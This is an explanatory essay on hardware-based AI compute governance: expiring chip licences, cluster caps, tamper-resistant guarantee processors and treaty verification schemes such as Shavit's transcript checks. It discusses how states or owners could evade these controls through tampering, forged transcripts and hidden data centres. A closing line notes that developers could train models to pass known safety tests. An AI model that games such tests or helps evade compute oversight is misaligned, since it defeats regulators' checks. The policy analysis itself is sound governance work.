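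In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described such a system as having a licence, a meter and a way to slow or stop the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how these parts fit together. Each licence names one chip, has a number and allows a fixed amount of work. The issuer signs it with a secret key. The chip stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can alter, so it can check a signature but can't produce one. It accepts a licence only if the signature is valid, the licence names that chip and the number is higher than the last one used. An owner therefore can't forge a licence, copy it to another chip or use it twice.

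The meter can count clock cycles, which are easy to track and roughly proportional to the work done. Suppose each licence gives an H100 enough cycles for 90 days of continuous use. At its peak rate, the chip could do at most

1,979 trillion × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²² operations

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would use up at least 6,500 such licences. The issuer would know an upper limit on each customer's computing without seeing any of the customer's data.

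Expiry matters because the owner controls which messages reach the chip. An owner could block a shutdown command but can't replace a licence that never arrives. The licence can arrive by any route, including a memory stick, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.

For a seller, expiring licences make selling a chip much more like renting it out. BIS can't recall a smuggled H200, but a licence issuer could refuse to renew the chip's licence. With 90-day licences, the chip would work for up to three months. Weekly licences would cut that to seven days, but operators would have to install about 13 times as many licences.

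A chip without a licence could also slow down instead of stopping. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and restricted its cache, a small, fast memory on the chip. With an eighth of the usual cache, the chip processed prompts at a fifth of its normal speed but generated answers almost as fast as before. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the generation of answers instead. They aimed to slow down AI systems that misbehave, but a regulator could use the same circuits on chips with expired licences. They tested running models, not training them, and nobody has yet built the circuits into a real chip.

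### A limit on linking chips

A limit on linking chips restricts large training runs more selectively, because training needs much more communication between chips than serving users does. In the best case, an H200 running a model with 70 billion parameters generates about 13,700 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, 256 chips would send out 14 megabytes of text a second, which a good home broadband line could carry. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates to the whole model several times a minute. For the same model, one set of 16-bit updates is 140 gigabytes, which would take almost three hours to send at that rate.

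Kulp and colleagues proposed a "fixed set", a group of chips that the manufacturer pairs permanently. The chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. Chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and a fixed set makes them hard to replace. An adjustable cap is more practical. It lets each chip work with any other approved chip, up to a maximum number that a trusted authority can raise or lower.

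### One chip under an adjustable cap

Suppose the cap is 256 chips unless the authority approves more. The number is invented, but the steps follow O'Gara and colleagues and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025).

At the factory, the chip generates a secret key that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer records the chip's identity and matching public key in a register, stores the authority's public key in the chip and sets the cap to 256. An exporter then sells this chip and 2,047 others to a cloud company in Malaysia. The company can resell the chip later, but the cap stays in place.

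In normal use, the company runs the chips in eight clusters of 256. Before a job starts, its software lists the chips that will communicate. The security processor on each chip reads the list and confirms that the cluster is within the cap. It then creates a temporary encryption key and sends it only to the chips on the list. Each chip encrypts everything it sends, so a chip that isn't on the list can't use it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits would reduce the slowdown, and the H100 already has them for its slower link to the host computer.

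The company can serve customers, adapt existing models and train small ones without asking for permission. At the speed DeepSeek achieved on its H800s, 256 chips would take about 15 months to repeat the training of V3 and more than 37 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

A customer now wants to train a model on all 2,048 chips for 60 days. The company sends the authority a list of the chips and a description of the job. The authority checks the chips against its register, perhaps audits the customer, and signs an approval that names the chips and an end date. Each chip verifies the signature and accepts the larger cluster. After 60 days, the cap returns to 256.

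A cap on the number of chips, like the one in the Qatar deal, allows more computing power as chips improve. By total processing performance, 256 of Nvidia's Rubin chips equal about 2,260 H100s, more than DeepSeek's cluster. The authority would have to lower the cap for each new generation of chips.

### A processor that checks agreed rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general design. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions would pass. This processor could sign statements about the chip's work (a form of attestation) or block work that breaks a rule. An early statement of the idea, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that officials be able to change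 the rules without replacing hardware.

A rule might forbid training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Enforcing it requires adding up operations across thousands of chips, and a simple running total would count some of them twice. For example, chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result and its running total to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends both back. If chip A adds the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000.

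Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each processor keep a separate count for every chip. When a result arrives, the processor compares its figure for each chip with the incoming figure and keeps the higher one. Chip A then records 2,000 operations for itself and 1,000 for chip B. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the data that chips already exchange. At the end, the owner could prove that a model was below the limit without revealing its exact size or contents.

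No processor of this kind can detect what a customer intends. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for weaknesses, where the calculation is the same whether the customer wants to repair them or exploit them. On-chip rules are therefore better suited to limiting the scale of training than to keeping chips out of military use.

Most of the system doesn't exist yet. One prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, which can help identify the type of work the chip is doing. Developers have also used existing security features to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Petrie and Aarne thought $10 million to $100 million could pay for a working version built around a modified network card, which data centres could add to existing servers.

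### How much tampering the limits must withstand

How secure a limit has to be depends on where the chip is going. CNAS distinguishes buyers who would barely try to defeat the limit, buyers who would spend heavily but want to avoid detection, and buyers who don't care whether they are detected. In Malaysia, where inspectors can visit, it may be enough for tampering to leave visible traces. In China, where they usually can't, the chip would have to resist tampering or stop working when someone tampers with it.

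Engineers already protect some small security devices by surrounding them with a fine conductive mesh. If the mesh is broken, the device erases its keys. An AI chip could also respond by destroying thousands of tiny fuses that it needs to run. AI chips are harder to enclose because air or liquid has to carry their heat through the barrier, and a B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and Aarne found four products with the highest American government rating for physical security, none of which has been publicly broken. They still think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though they couldn't estimate the cost per chip.

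That cost is what matters for export controls, since tampering with a few chips is of little use for training:

cost per unlocked chip = research cost ÷ number of chips unlocked + work on each chip + value of chips ruined in the process

In October 2026, H200 servers in mainland China cost about $82,000 more per chip than those in Megaspeed's records. If buyers would pay a similar premium for an unlocked chip, an enclosure that made unlocking cost $20,000 wouldn't deter them. The research cost per chip also falls as an attacker unlocks more chips, so a method that works on every chip of one model is much more dangerous than one that takes weeks of skilled labour per chip.

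Firmware is easier to deploy than new hardware, but it offers less protection. CNAS suggested that updates could add an early form of operating licence to chips already planned for export, but a single flaw in the firmware might defeat the limit on every chip that runs it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would check for authorisation and block part of the chip's work without it. This would remove the single point of failure, but it could not be applied to chips that have already been made.

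The issuer's signing key is another single point of failure. A thief could use it to sign licences for every chip that accepts it. If the issuer lost the key, it couldn't renew any licences. Keeping the key offline makes theft harder, and splitting it among several holders protects against both theft and loss.

### AI's gains in hacking and cryptography

Most of these designs date from 2024 and 2025, before AI models became as good at breaking into computer systems as they are now. A licence issuer's network is an obvious target for an attacker with such a model. That strengthens the case for splitting the signing key, because the attacker would then have to break into several organisations instead of one.

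The guarantee processor may be easier to defend because it can be small and simple, and developers can use the same AI models to search its code for flaws before they sell it. Expiring licences also help with flaws found later, because the issuer can refuse to renew a chip's licence until its owner installs the patch. Physical tampering still takes equipment and skilled people, so AI has probably changed that threat less.

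An AI chip may stay in use for years with a public key that nobody can change. If advances in cryptography let someone break the signature method behind that key, they could forge licences for every chip that relies on the method. A firmware update might not solve the problem, because the chip would use the same method to check that the update was genuine.

Petrie and Aarne recommended signatures designed to resist quantum computers, partly because AI might speed up quantum computing. These signatures may not be enough, because AI models have become much better at mathematics since 2025 and could help find weaknesses in the newer methods too. A cautious designer would make chips require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. This would barely slow the chips, because they check a licence only every few weeks or months.

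### Lead time and chips without limits

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading chip companies could make the hardware secure enough in 18 months to four years. Getting that hardware into most of the chips used for frontier models would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to change all the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier models, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the limits would cover most frontier computing sometime between late 2030 and late 2034. Retrofitted network cards could be quicker, but large cloud companies would have to replace equipment they designed themselves.

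*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that until then, a large share of the world's computing power would remain outside any such system. A cluster of 60,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and that many chips is only 0.25% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. On-chip limits could therefore restrict training runs much larger than today's, but they come too late to stop companies that already have the chips from training models as capable as current ones.

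The unrestricted chips that Chinese companies already have also weaken the case for selling them capped ones. Suppose Tencent bought 75,000 capped chips and used them to serve its customers. It could then move the unrestricted chips that had been doing that work to training. The capped chips would help Tencent train a larger model even if the limit on them worked perfectly. This effect would shrink as Tencent's older chips wore out, unless Tencent could replace them with Huawei's, which wouldn't have an American cap.

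Because the cluster limit works by restricting fast links, it also becomes less effective as training methods need less communication between chips. Researchers are developing such methods, and not only to avoid controls. American companies want to train one model across several data centres because it is hard to find enough electricity for a single huge site. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to affect cluster limits much more than operating licences, which count each chip's work however the chips are connected. An authority could reduce the amount of data that may leave a small cluster, but at some point this would interfere with ordinary customers.

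### What sellers and buyers would get in return

Nvidia has little reason to add a limit that customers dislike unless doing so increases its sales. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise chip companies better access to export markets if they build in specified security features. This could include ending the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. A later CNAS report (2024) proposed a smaller reward, exempting chips with the right features from new restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, proposes keeping all existing controls and adding more for less secure chips.

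For a buyer, the original CNAS plan would replace part of the cut-off with a graduated control, while the rebuilding.tech plan would keep the cut-off and add a graduated control. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments might need extremely high confidence in the technology before they relaxed existing rules. They think the technology is more likely to keep controls from spreading to more countries. That would still help Malaysia a good deal, since it now needs American licences for most of its AI chips and inspectors could check for tampering there.

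### Who holds the keys

The main political objection is that a state that controls the licences could use them to cut off other countries. This would be more powerful than an export ban in one respect, because a ban leaves a country with the chips it already has. If Washington alone signed the licences, it could stop every licensed chip in Malaysia within three months by not renewing them. The Malaysian government would have to consider that whenever it disagreed with the United States about anything else.

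Buyers may prefer a supplier that can't do this even if they doubt that Washington would. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more room foreign competitors have to offer trusted alternatives. The Clipper chip is a discouraging precedent. The US National Security Agency designed it in the 1990s for encrypted phones, with a built-in way for the government to listen, but privacy concerns and technical weaknesses kept it from being widely adopted. The comparison is only partly fair, because an operating licence doesn't require anyone to read the user's data, but a foreign buyer may not care much about the difference.

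Supporters of on-chip limits reply that nobody has to hold the switch alone. As *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) puts it, the licence-signing key is the "locus of governance authority", and several parties can share it. A chip could accept a licence only if a set number of holders, *k* out of *n*, had signed it. Then *k* holders can keep a chip running, and it takes *n* − *k* + 1 to stop it by refusing to sign. With five holders:

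| Signatures required | Holders needed to keep a chip running | Holders needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures would make the cut-off problem worse, because any one holder could stop a buyer's chips from working. Requiring only one would protect buyers, but a single government friendly to a buyer could keep any of its chips running. Requiring three of the five protects against both problems, as long as the holders don't simply follow one member of the group. If the five were the United States and four close allies, China probably wouldn't regard the key as shared.

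Petrie and colleagues add a fallback that they compare to a bill of rights. When a licence expires, the chip would return to a basic set of permitted uses, such as work in a small cluster, instead of shutting down. In the Malaysian example, a political quarrel could then stop the company's large training runs but not its ordinary business. The drawback is that nobody could force owners to repair a flaw in the fallback rules, because the chip would keep working without anyone's approval.

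Buyers also need to know that the chip contains no hidden switch besides the agreed one. Publishing the design of the guarantee processor would let their experts examine it, but they would still have to confirm that the factory built the processor to that design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available methods, finds that none gives enough protection by itself, and recommends combining several.

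*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that two groups of countries that don't trust each other's factories could each supply a processor for the chip, which would run only when the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie guess that this might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The arrangement would prevent either side from secretly permitting forbidden work, but either could still stop the chip by making its processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne describe a version with three processors and a majority vote, which would solve that problem if the two groups could find a third supplier they both trusted.

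Sharing the keys would also prevent Washington from using the licences to put pressure on a buyer over trade or Taiwan, or from tightening the rules alone to protect an American lead. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep anyone from training dangerous models without oversight, but officials who want export controls to give them leverage would probably prefer to hold the only key.

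## Proposals for mutual inspection of computing power between states

Rival governments could inspect how each side uses AI chips instead of building limits into the chips. The United States and China might agree, for example, not to train models above a certain size, or not to do so without certain safety tests, and inspectors would confirm that both were complying. The United States could then sell chips to China and still limit the work that worries it most. No such agreement exists, and the technology for checking one is unfinished, but researchers have worked out in some detail how verification could work.

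### What inspectors would have to check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. For the work a government declares, inspectors have to confirm that each model came from the training run described, and that the model, its data and its code meet the rules. The other two tasks are to detect any work hidden in data centres that inspectors know about, and any in secret data centres.

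A state that wanted to cheat would choose the kind of violation inspectors were least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site, the state would use a hidden site, and its chance of being caught would be about 20%.

Inspectors could look for hidden work at a known site by comparing the declared work with the electricity used. Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s declares work that would keep 60% of the chips busy for two months, but power meter readings suggest that 90% were busy. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, the 30,000 chips unaccounted for could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, half of a 10²⁶-operation training run.

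Secret data centres are harder to check for because inspectors can't visit sites they don't know about. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists several methods that a government can use without the other state's permission, including satellite and thermal images, electricity data and tips from insiders. A cluster of 60,000 H100s draws more than 75 megawatts before cooling, which is difficult to conceal in one place. A state might try to hide a cluster on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal one, which nobody had seriously investigated before. It is unclear whether anyone could build an undersea cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

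Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This spares universities and small companies from inspection, but it also leaves small military systems uninspected.

### Shavit's scheme, step by step

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to check training runs without showing inspectors the developer's data or models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.)

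The scheme would start with a register of every data-centre AI chip and its owner. An international body would count chips as they left the factories and update the register whenever an owner resold or scrapped one. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, so counting their output is feasible if the host governments cooperate.

While a chip is training a model, its memory holds part of the model's weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses training and saves a copy of that part to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy and stores it where the owner can't alter it. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one number in the copy changes. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the next copy was due could load harmless weights just beforehand.

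The developer keeps a training transcript for each run, with the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints of the whole model. At this stage it gives the inspectors only hashes of the transcript, which reveal nothing about the contents but prevent the developer from changing them later.

The inspectors then choose chips at random by serial number. They visit the data centre, or the owner sends the chips to a neutral site. The inspectors confirm that each chip is the one they chose, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. For every hash, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it.

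The last step takes place on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the real transcript, and the cluster confirms that it matches the hashes. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the cluster repeats only some of the intervals between checkpoints. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two should be very close, though small random differences in the hardware will keep them from matching exactly. If a run had 1,000 intervals and the cluster repeated ten, the check would take about 1% of the original computation. The cluster can then test the finished model against the rules and report only whether it passed.

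### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need only one chip with a copy from a forbidden run to prove a violation, so the odds work as they do in spot checks for missing chips. If a share *q* of an owner's chips hold such evidence, the number to inspect for a probability *p* of finding at least one is

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)

Suppose that Tencent received all 75,000 Nvidia chips that BIS has approved for it, that these are H200s and its only chips, and that an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H200 does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A forbidden run spread over a year would therefore need at least

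10²⁶ ÷ (8.6 × 10¹⁹ × 365) ≈ 3,200 chips

Shavit assumes that each chip saves a copy every ten days on average and that inspectors examine copies from the past 30 days. A chip used in the run then has a 95% chance of holding at least one, so about 4% of Tencent's chips would hold evidence. Inspectors would have to examine about 56 chips a year, or five a month, to have a 90% chance of catching the run. Doubling the inspections would raise the chance to 99%.

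Training faster or slower would do little to help Tencent avoid detection. A one-month run would use more than 38,000 chips, and inspectors could catch it by examining four chips that month. Real training runs are also easier to catch because they fall well short of the chips' peak speed and so need more chips.

A copy saved before the run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped the run in time. These numbers therefore apply to runs that reach twice the limit. An agreement could compensate for this weakness by setting the limit at half the size that worries its members.

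Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232 inspectors, if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The world probably already has more computing power than Shavit assumed, since Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026 alone. But frontier training runs have grown too, and for runs of 10²⁶ operations, the same calculation gives only 23 inspectors. Both figures leave out the staff who would check transcripts and look for secret sites, which would probably be the harder jobs.

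### Where a cheat could get through

The scheme depends on detecting forged transcripts, and no known method provably does so. Shavit adapted the rerunning of training intervals from "proof of learning", a technique for showing who trained a model, and other researchers have fooled the original version. A government trying to hide a training run would be harder to catch than a model thief, because it would know the true transcript and might spend more on the forgery than on the run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still classes this kind of check as one that takes little compute but is only statistically reliable.

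Inspectors could make forgery harder by requiring developers to commit to their data and settings before training starts. Developers would then have to forge a transcript without knowing which weights the chips would save. Advance commitment doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces much of its own training data during training. Inspectors could also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

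AI chips also do other work, such as modelling the climate, and the firmware can't reliably identify which jobs it should record. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips at first and press owners to have more of them monitored over time. In the meantime, inspectors could say only that the monitored chips hadn't been used to break the rules.

Chips that are missing from the register are a bigger problem for an agreement with China. If SemiAnalysis is right, as many as 1.2 million restricted Nvidia chips have ended up there, enough for 20 clusters that could each complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Sampling chips from the register at random can't catch those that aren't on it, so an agreement would probably have to let owners register smuggled chips without punishment.

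### Devices, people and a neutral data centre

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, to avoid relying on any single method. Each layer could in principle check compliance on its own. One uses security features in the chips. Two use separate devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work.

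The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need little new technology. A frontier training run involves many employees, and a government can't be sure all of them will keep quiet. But Baker and colleagues can't say how effective whistleblowing would be, since it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. It would probably work less well in China, where a whistleblower could expect severe punishment. The technical layers reveal more, but Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

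In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more optimistic. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on the work done in data centres today but could after five years of serious effort, even assuming that developers can train a model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

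The plan relies on a neutral data centre that the rival states would build and guard together. Each country's data centres would produce cryptographic commitments, which work like Shavit's hashes, for all their data and code. When inspectors wanted to check something, the owner would send the real data, encrypted, to the neutral data centre. The inspecting state would send its tests, which it could also keep secret, and both sides would see only the results.

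The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices that record all traffic on a data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. New features inside AI chips would take several years. The devices can also use older, simpler chips, which makes them easier for both countries to inspect or even manufacture together.

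*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) follows this approach. It describes a device that sits on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world and fingerprints everything going in or out. Monitoring one link is much simpler than monitoring every server. But the fingerprints are only raw evidence, and inspectors still need another method to establish what the clusters computed and whether it was allowed.

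Inspectors could begin visiting declared data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The survey also cites an auditing framework by Brundage and colleagues. Its strictest level, which they consider "not yet technically and organizationally feasible", combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception. No rival governments have announced a joint trial of any of these methods.

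### A much lower limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, has drafted an agreement with the more drastic aim of stopping anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until someone knows how to do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s under monitoring. If each chip ran as fast as DeepSeek's did when training V3, 16 H100s would take six years to reach the training limit.

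MIRI calls these numbers guesses and leaves the details of inspections to later negotiation, as the nuclear treaties did. In the Tencent example, the low limit of 10²⁴ operations would raise the number of chips to inspect from 56 to about 5,700 a year, so inspectors would probably need to monitor data centres continuously instead of sampling their chips.

A related draft treaty, quoted in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), would also forbid activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. These activities could include research by a few people with few chips, so inspectors would have to look at laboratories and staff as well as hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they might do this and warns that governments could misuse the same methods.

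*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a less drastic treaty, under which developers could exceed a compute threshold if they passed audits. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause a developer's work if the risks were unacceptable. Inspectors would have to agree on what counts as dangerous, which is harder than agreeing on a number of operations.

The proposals make different demands on the states that join:

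| Approach | Time to readiness | Access it requires | Trust it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved weights and transcripts | Unknown, since nobody can yet reliably detect forgeries | New firmware and visits to a sample of chips | The firmware, the chip register and a shared cluster |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Short | Contact with staff | That enough staff will tell the truth |
| Security features in existing chips | Possibly short for newer chips | Inspection and constant monitoring of hardware | The chip's designer and factory |
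| Network devices | Months for the devices, a few years for the whole system | Devices in every large data centre, and monitoring | Jointly inspected devices and a neutral data centre |
| MIRI's cap on training | Visits could start now, but details remain open | Monitoring of even small clusters, and oversight of research | The inspecting body, and members' willingness to stop |

### What chips have in common with uranium

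Supporters of mutual inspection often point to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections. In return, they kept the right to nuclear energy and received help developing it. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, much as the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one. Shavit counts nine countries with nuclear weapons and 33 with nuclear power.

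IAEA inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material at each site and verify them through visits, cameras, satellite images and tests for tiny particles. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines each of the agency's tools to see which could work for AI. Accounting for material is the closest match to a chip register. Testing for particles has no real equivalent, because a chip keeps no physical trace of its past computations unless someone has designed it to keep records.

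| | Enriched uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | About 8 kg of plutonium, which hardly changes | Thousands of chips for a frontier model, and fewer as methods improve |
| Signs of misuse | Radiation and stray particles | Power use and heat, which don't reveal the task |
| Useful life | Thousands of years for plutonium | A few years |
| Final product | A bomb, which takes more material to duplicate | A model, which anyone who has the file can copy |

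Some of these differences favour AI inspectors. A chip missing from a register in 2026 will matter much less by 2032, whereas a kilogram of plutonium missing since 1990 still matters. The last difference is the worst for inspectors, because if they discover a forbidden run after it has finished, the developer may already have copied the model to places they will never find. An inspection system for AI therefore has to catch violations during training, which usually takes only months.

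The treaty's record also contains two warnings. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years. The IAEA had concentrated on the material Iraq declared. It later got wider powers to look for undeclared activity, but only in countries that agreed to them.

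The treaty is also a poor model for an agreement between the United States and China because it recognises both as nuclear powers, so neither has to accept inspections of its weapons programme. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah. Inspectors at the gates of TSMC's and SMIC's factories could similarly count chips. But counting missiles didn't require anyone to look at the other side's most valuable software, and even these arrangements didn't last. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the last remaining treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

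### Do export controls help or hinder an agreement?

One view is that export controls are a precondition for mutual inspection. An agreement needs a register of chips, and BIS already needs much of the same information to enforce its rules. Controls also give Washington restrictions it can offer to lift. Shavit suggested that the two governments could agree on permitted uses for restricted chips, and that Washington might reverse some restrictions if inspectors could confirm compliance. Baker and colleagues make a similar case for replacing country-wide bans with checks on how buyers use exported chips.

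Nuclear history supports this view. After India's nuclear test, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls. In 1992 its members agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that put all their nuclear activities under inspection, with exceptions for the recognised nuclear powers. A similar rule for chips would be a graduated export control that makes access conditional on inspection.

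The opposing view is that a cut-off gives China less and less reason to join an inspection agreement. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If those companies become self-sufficient, an offer of American chips will be worth little. Controls can also make it harder to keep a register of chips, because smugglers hide chips that honest buyers would have declared, and more production moves to Chinese factories whose output only Beijing can count.

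Both views may be right, but about different periods. Huawei still supplies far less computing power than Nvidia, so access to American chips should be worth a great deal to Beijing now. But a full inspection system would take about five years to develop, according to Harack and colleagues, so one started in January 2027 would be ready around 2032. By then Huawei may be making many more chips, and access to American ones would probably be worth much less. Governments that wanted an earlier agreement would have to rely on visits, staff interviews and simple network devices, and accept that these miss some violations.

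The offer may already be weaker than it looks, because Beijing has turned away H200s that it could have bought without allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Beijing would probably also want a promise of supply that a later US president couldn't easily break.

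Chinese leaders might accept inspectors mainly to stop American companies from building something that frightened them, rather than to obtain chips. Moscow similarly accepted missile inspections because it wanted limits on American forces. The obstacle would then be the United States, which has far more computing power and so would give up more under an equal limit. It would also have to let Chinese inspectors, or a body that Beijing trusted, into American data centres.

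Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem. They recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors see only what the agreement covers. They also suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check and fit with monitors before an army moved them to a secret location.

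### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China have talked about AI since 2024 but haven't agreed to any inspections. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

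Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Export controls on chips were not on the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are nearly the same and mention no limits on computing power or training. CBS News reports that the two presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

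In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding would be very difficult to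 verify, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer made a decision or just approved what a computer recommended. Harack and colleagues expect checks on AI weapons to remain limited even after five years of work.

The plan to share testing methods is more useful for a future inspection agreement. A rule against dangerous models means little unless both countries accept the same tests for danger, and officials can start comparing tests without opening any data centres to inspectors. Each government would still want to keep some tests secret, because a developer that knew all the questions could train its model to pass.
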